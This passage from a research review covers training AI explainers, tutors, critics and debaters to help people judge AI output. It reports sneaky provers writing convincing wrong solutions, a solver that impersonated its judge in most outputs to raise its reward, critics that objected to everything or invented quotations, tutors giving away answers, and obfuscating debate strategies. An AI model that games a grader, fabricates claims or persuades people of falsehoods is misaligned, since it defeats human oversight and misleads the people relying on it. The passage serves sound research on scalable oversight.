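If the student solves such problems 40% of the time before the lesson and 55% after it, the gain is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. The tutor gets a penalty instead of this reward if it states anything false or gives the student the solution.

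The new test didn't stop tutors from giving away answers. A tutor trained without the rules against falsehoods and giving away the solution gave it away in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the full method. Yet its student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 compared with 0.25. Macina and colleagues conclude that training doesn't remove a habit that doesn't reduce the student's gain. Giving away answers didn't reduce it here partly because the simulated student is a fixed language model, which can't become lazy or discouraged as a person can. The comparison used one small model and one training run per version.

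The reward also discouraged a good teaching habit. Tutors normally withdraw their help as a student improves, for example by assigning work to do alone. The largest trained tutor never did this, because each conversation covered a single problem and independent work would have helped only later. A decision-support system that learns case by case could similarly never learn to reduce its help as its user improves.

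Tests with people are rarer. In *StudentSim* (2026), a chess tutor did better in a human study when it had been trained with a specialized student simulator than when GPT-5.4 had played the student. But the tutor's reward included the quality of the student's move right after reading the advice, so that part of the reward is closer to a decision reward than to a test of later skill. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, finds that language-model tutors can improve learning, but that evidence on new problems or after a delay is especially thin.

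Collecting that evidence from people is hard. By the formula used earlier, detecting a drop from 77% to 71% on a later test takes about 830 independent answers per group. Each result also reflects every explanation the person has read since the last test, so it is hard to tell which ones helped. A hospital can't withhold good advice on real patients to see how clinicians manage without it, so it would have to test clinicians on old cases.

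### Explaining what people are likely to get wrong

People can sometimes learn more without giving up accuracy now. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used a model to predict what an average person would choose in each case. If the AI preferred a different option, the explanation covered only the differences between the two. For example, if a clinician would probably suspect pneumonia but the AI suspected heart failure, the explanation would leave out the symptoms that both illnesses share.

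In an experiment with 628 people who chose exercises for others, these explanations improved people's later unaided decisions significantly more than ordinary explanations that listed everything in favour of the AI's choice. Decisions made with the AI's help were no less accurate. Comparing the AI's choice with a random alternative seemed to teach people less, though the difference was only marginally significant. This suggests that predicting people's actual mistakes may matter.

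The method relies on the same kind of prediction that Li and Yin used to mislead people, but its explanation openly compares the AI's answer with the answer a person would probably have given. The explanation would still work if the reader knew how the system had chosen it. The researchers designed this format by hand and measured learning only over a short period. Nobody yet knows whether an explainer rewarded for later success would learn to produce similar explanations, or whether people would keep what they learned.

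## Can trained explanations help people check AI systems that know more than they do?

A decision reward requires the correct answer to every training case. Those answers are available for old X-rays and Reddit posts, but people most need help with questions nobody can readily answer, such as whether a long program contains a hidden security flaw. The problem of supervising an AI whose work people can't judge unaided is called scalable oversight.

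The usual approach is to train the explainer on tasks with known answers, test it on readers who lack the time or knowledge to find those answers, and hope that the skill carries over to tasks whose answers nobody knows. This assumes that the explainer learns to make claims easy to check in general, not just to write what works for school mathematics. It also assumes that a hurried reader is a fair substitute for an expert facing a more capable system, even though the hurried reader could find the error given an hour and the expert might never find it. Finally, it assumes that the explainer behaves the same way when nobody can check it. A model that had learned to follow its grader, as in the tests by Højmark and colleagues, might be honest only where the grader has the answers.

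### Solutions that a weaker model can check

An early attempt at OpenAI, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), began with a model rewarded only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model's solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people got worse at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

The researchers then set up a game between two models. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. Each round has two steps:

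1. The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions, including ones from earlier rounds, and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two randomly assigned roles. In the helpful role it should be right and convincing, and in the sneaky role it should be wrong and convincing.

The sneaky solutions give the verifier harder training examples in the next round. In the table, v is how far above average a solution's score is for that problem and role.

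| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with an above-average score | v | −v |
| Wrong, with an above-average score | −v | v |
| Any other solution | −1 | −1 |

Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments of the solutions from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds for each one. Over successive rounds of the game, the contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were correct far more often than the original model's, but only about as easy to judge. The prover was also less accurate than the model trained only on correctness. The researchers suggest that a second model could avoid this loss of accuracy by rewriting finished solutions for readers.

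The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch. This result comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. The game also worked poorly when the verifier was extremely small or as large as the prover. Most adults could solve these problems with a few more minutes, so the experiment tested people who were short of time rather than people who knew less than the AI.

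### Planting errors to create known answers

Developers can also plant mistakes so that they know the right answers in advance. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* to train CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

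This is an approval reward, but the raters already knew about at least one real bug, so a critique that missed it was unlikely to win their approval. Without the planted bugs, raters agreed less often, and the resulting critics did much worse in automated tests.

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims tended to catch more real bugs but also include more false ones.

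Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone. Their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so they helped mainly by removing invented bugs. The researchers measured the quality of the critiques but not whether people who read them would correctly accept or reject the code, so we don't know how many good programs people would reject because of an invented bug.

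McAleese and colleagues also tested whether CriticGPT could find problems outside code. They ran it on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave ratings that low to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless.

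This suggests that the skill carried over to some extent, but the comparison is uneven because CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the first group. Nobody knew the right ratings either, so the researchers could measure only whether people agreed with the critic, and a persuasive but mistaken critique would also have raised the 24%.

### Evidence without a verdict

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision of AI, includes the question of whether people ignore AI assistance or follow it uncritically. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, suggests that the answer depends on what the assistant shows. Raters in the study judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. All 1,918 sentences had reliable labels. An AI that searched the web was right on 87.7% of them, while individual raters were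 right 75.1% of the time.

The researchers first divided the work between the people and the AI. The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid checks that gave the most common answer. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Using the raters' answers for these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than the AI or the raters achieved alone. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

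They then tested nine forms of assistance, with about 72 people in each group. The table shows accuracy with some of these forms on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no assistance |
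| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no assistance |
| Two opposed cases, one for each verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the search results with quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy overall, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Unaided raters appear from the table to have averaged closer to 67%, so the exact gain is uncertain. The quotes were copied word for word from web pages, so they could still be useful when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts led people to follow the AI when it was wrong, a risk that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns about.

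The whole system later reached 91.3% accuracy with a larger group of raters who saw quoted evidence. But people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In a further round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer significantly helped raters on the low-confidence sentences, and showing them everything made them less accurate. An explainer trained on beginners' decisions could become useless or harmful as its readers improve.

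Jain and colleagues didn't train their assistant on raters' decisions. Their results are still relevant to training, because a developer can train an explainer to present only evidence, without a verdict.

### Why two explanations might be better than one

Quoted evidence helps little if the reader can't judge it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a solution called debate, in which two equally capable AIs argue for different answers and a person decides which is right.

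Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one is false. A reader with time to check five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the false one. An opponent who knows the subject can point to it, so the reader only has to check that step. The proposal relies on false arguments being harder to defend than true ones.

In an early test, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters argued about a text that the judges couldn't see. People were right 88% of the time after reading the debates and 60% without help, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey. The test also compared debate with a single adviser. Judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was, because advisers arguing for wrong answers gained more than those arguing for right ones. Wen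 and colleagues found that approval training can have a similar effect.

Two teams have since tested debate on people without hiding a text from them, though neither team trained its debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, and half were sceptical of mainstream views on it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half started with a false belief about the topic.

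| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments. In the second, people in the debate group started well below the others, so they had more room to improve. They finished about 9 points ahead, but with only 80 to 90 people per group, chance could explain a gap of that size.

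The single adviser was also a weak competitor, since it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. From the results that Rahman and colleagues report, we can work out that people ended up agreeing with a right adviser in 84% of sessions and with a wrong one in 63%. If an adviser is right in a share g of cases and people keep agreeing at these rates, then

accuracy = 0.84g + 0.37(1 − g)

A single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would probably have done better than debate's 70.1%. The case for debate is strongest when nobody knows how often an AI is right, or when it may have learned to mislead.

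The two opposed cases in the fact-checking study were a simple form of debate, and they didn't help the raters. Jain and colleagues point out that the raters had twice as much text to read as with any other form of assistance and may have ignored it.

UK AISI also says that pooling several raters' answers and weighting them by confidence might improve results. Carro and colleagues tried both, combining individual answers into group votes. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it when votes were weighted by confidence, and from 43.1% to 62.5% when all votes counted equally. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards made no further difference.

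### How a false argument can still win

An opponent can point out a weakness in an argument, but the reader still has to recognize it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), even though the other side could reply.

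The researchers kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six language models, so an average trick might have less effect. They also told the debaters which tricks to use, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce these tricks. But a reward for winning would reinforce any trick that worked this well. Only 30% of people correctly identified the side with the trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

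People were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% of the time) than when it spoke second (41%). Each of the four stories used only one speaking order, so the gap may exist because two of the stories were harder.

A more fundamental objection is that the opponent may be unable to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who splits a question into many smaller ones and answers exactly one wrongly, but neither side can feasibly work out which one.

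For example, a debater might claim that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, divide the possible factors into 100 ranges, and say that each range contains none. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the 100 statements must be false. But nobody knows a fast way to factor such a number, so the opponent can't say which. If the reader judges the debate by whether the opponent can identify the false statement, the debater wins with a false argument.

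The paper proposes that the opponent estimate how likely each smaller answer is to be right, so that it doesn't have to identify the wrong one. The paper also proves results about this version of debate, but UK AISI notes that nobody has tested it empirically and lists a trial with people as an open problem.

### Training the debaters

Debate is attractive for training because the reward can come from a judge's verdict, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this at Google DeepMind. One model learned to play both a solver, which answers mathematics problems, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model acted as the judge, reading both sides and giving its verdict eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic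 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add text that impersonated the judge, and this text appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked higher and then held steady.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
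| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between judge-only training and training on correct answers. The gain is only two points, but the stability is valuable because a developer without correct answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

Training also produced unwanted behaviour in the critic. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for winning, and it learned to object to almost everything. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, the critic made up quotations.

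Kenton and colleagues also tried something closer to a decision reward, using known answers to reward the critic when the judge reached the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so convincing the judge was evidently harder to learn. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy.

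In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debates about code and logic puzzles helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. The judge may therefore have used the critic mainly as a second opinion, just as HD-RL's readers may have used its cues as a hidden recommendation.

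No people judged the debates in either study, and models can respond to debate differently from people. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised the accuracy of one model judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%. The accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop wasn't statistically significant. A critic trained to persuade a model might therefore be less useful to people, or mislead them in ways that tests with the model judge didn't reveal.

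### Testing whether the skill carries over

The most direct test would be to train an explainer on subjects with known answers, then measure people's decisions on a different subject whose answers the researchers had but never used in training. None of these experiments included this test. Kirchner and colleagues used a single set of mathematics problems, though they expect that training on many subjects would help the skill carry over to new ones. Kenton and colleagues call transfer to tasks without checkable answers the most critical open question about their method.

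The test would need only a few hundred independent decisions per group to detect a 10-point rise in accuracy. If the explainer helped only on the subjects it was trained on, developers would have little reason to trust it on questions that nobody can answer.

A good result would still apply only to subjects where someone has the answers, and Jain and colleagues expect reliable labels to become harder to collect as AI improves. To extend the test beyond those subjects, researchers could insert a flaw into a long proof or an experimental plan and count how often readers find it with the explainer's help, even if nobody can confirm that the rest of the document is correct. But people can plant only the kinds of mistakes they can think of, and an AI that knows more than they do may make other kinds.
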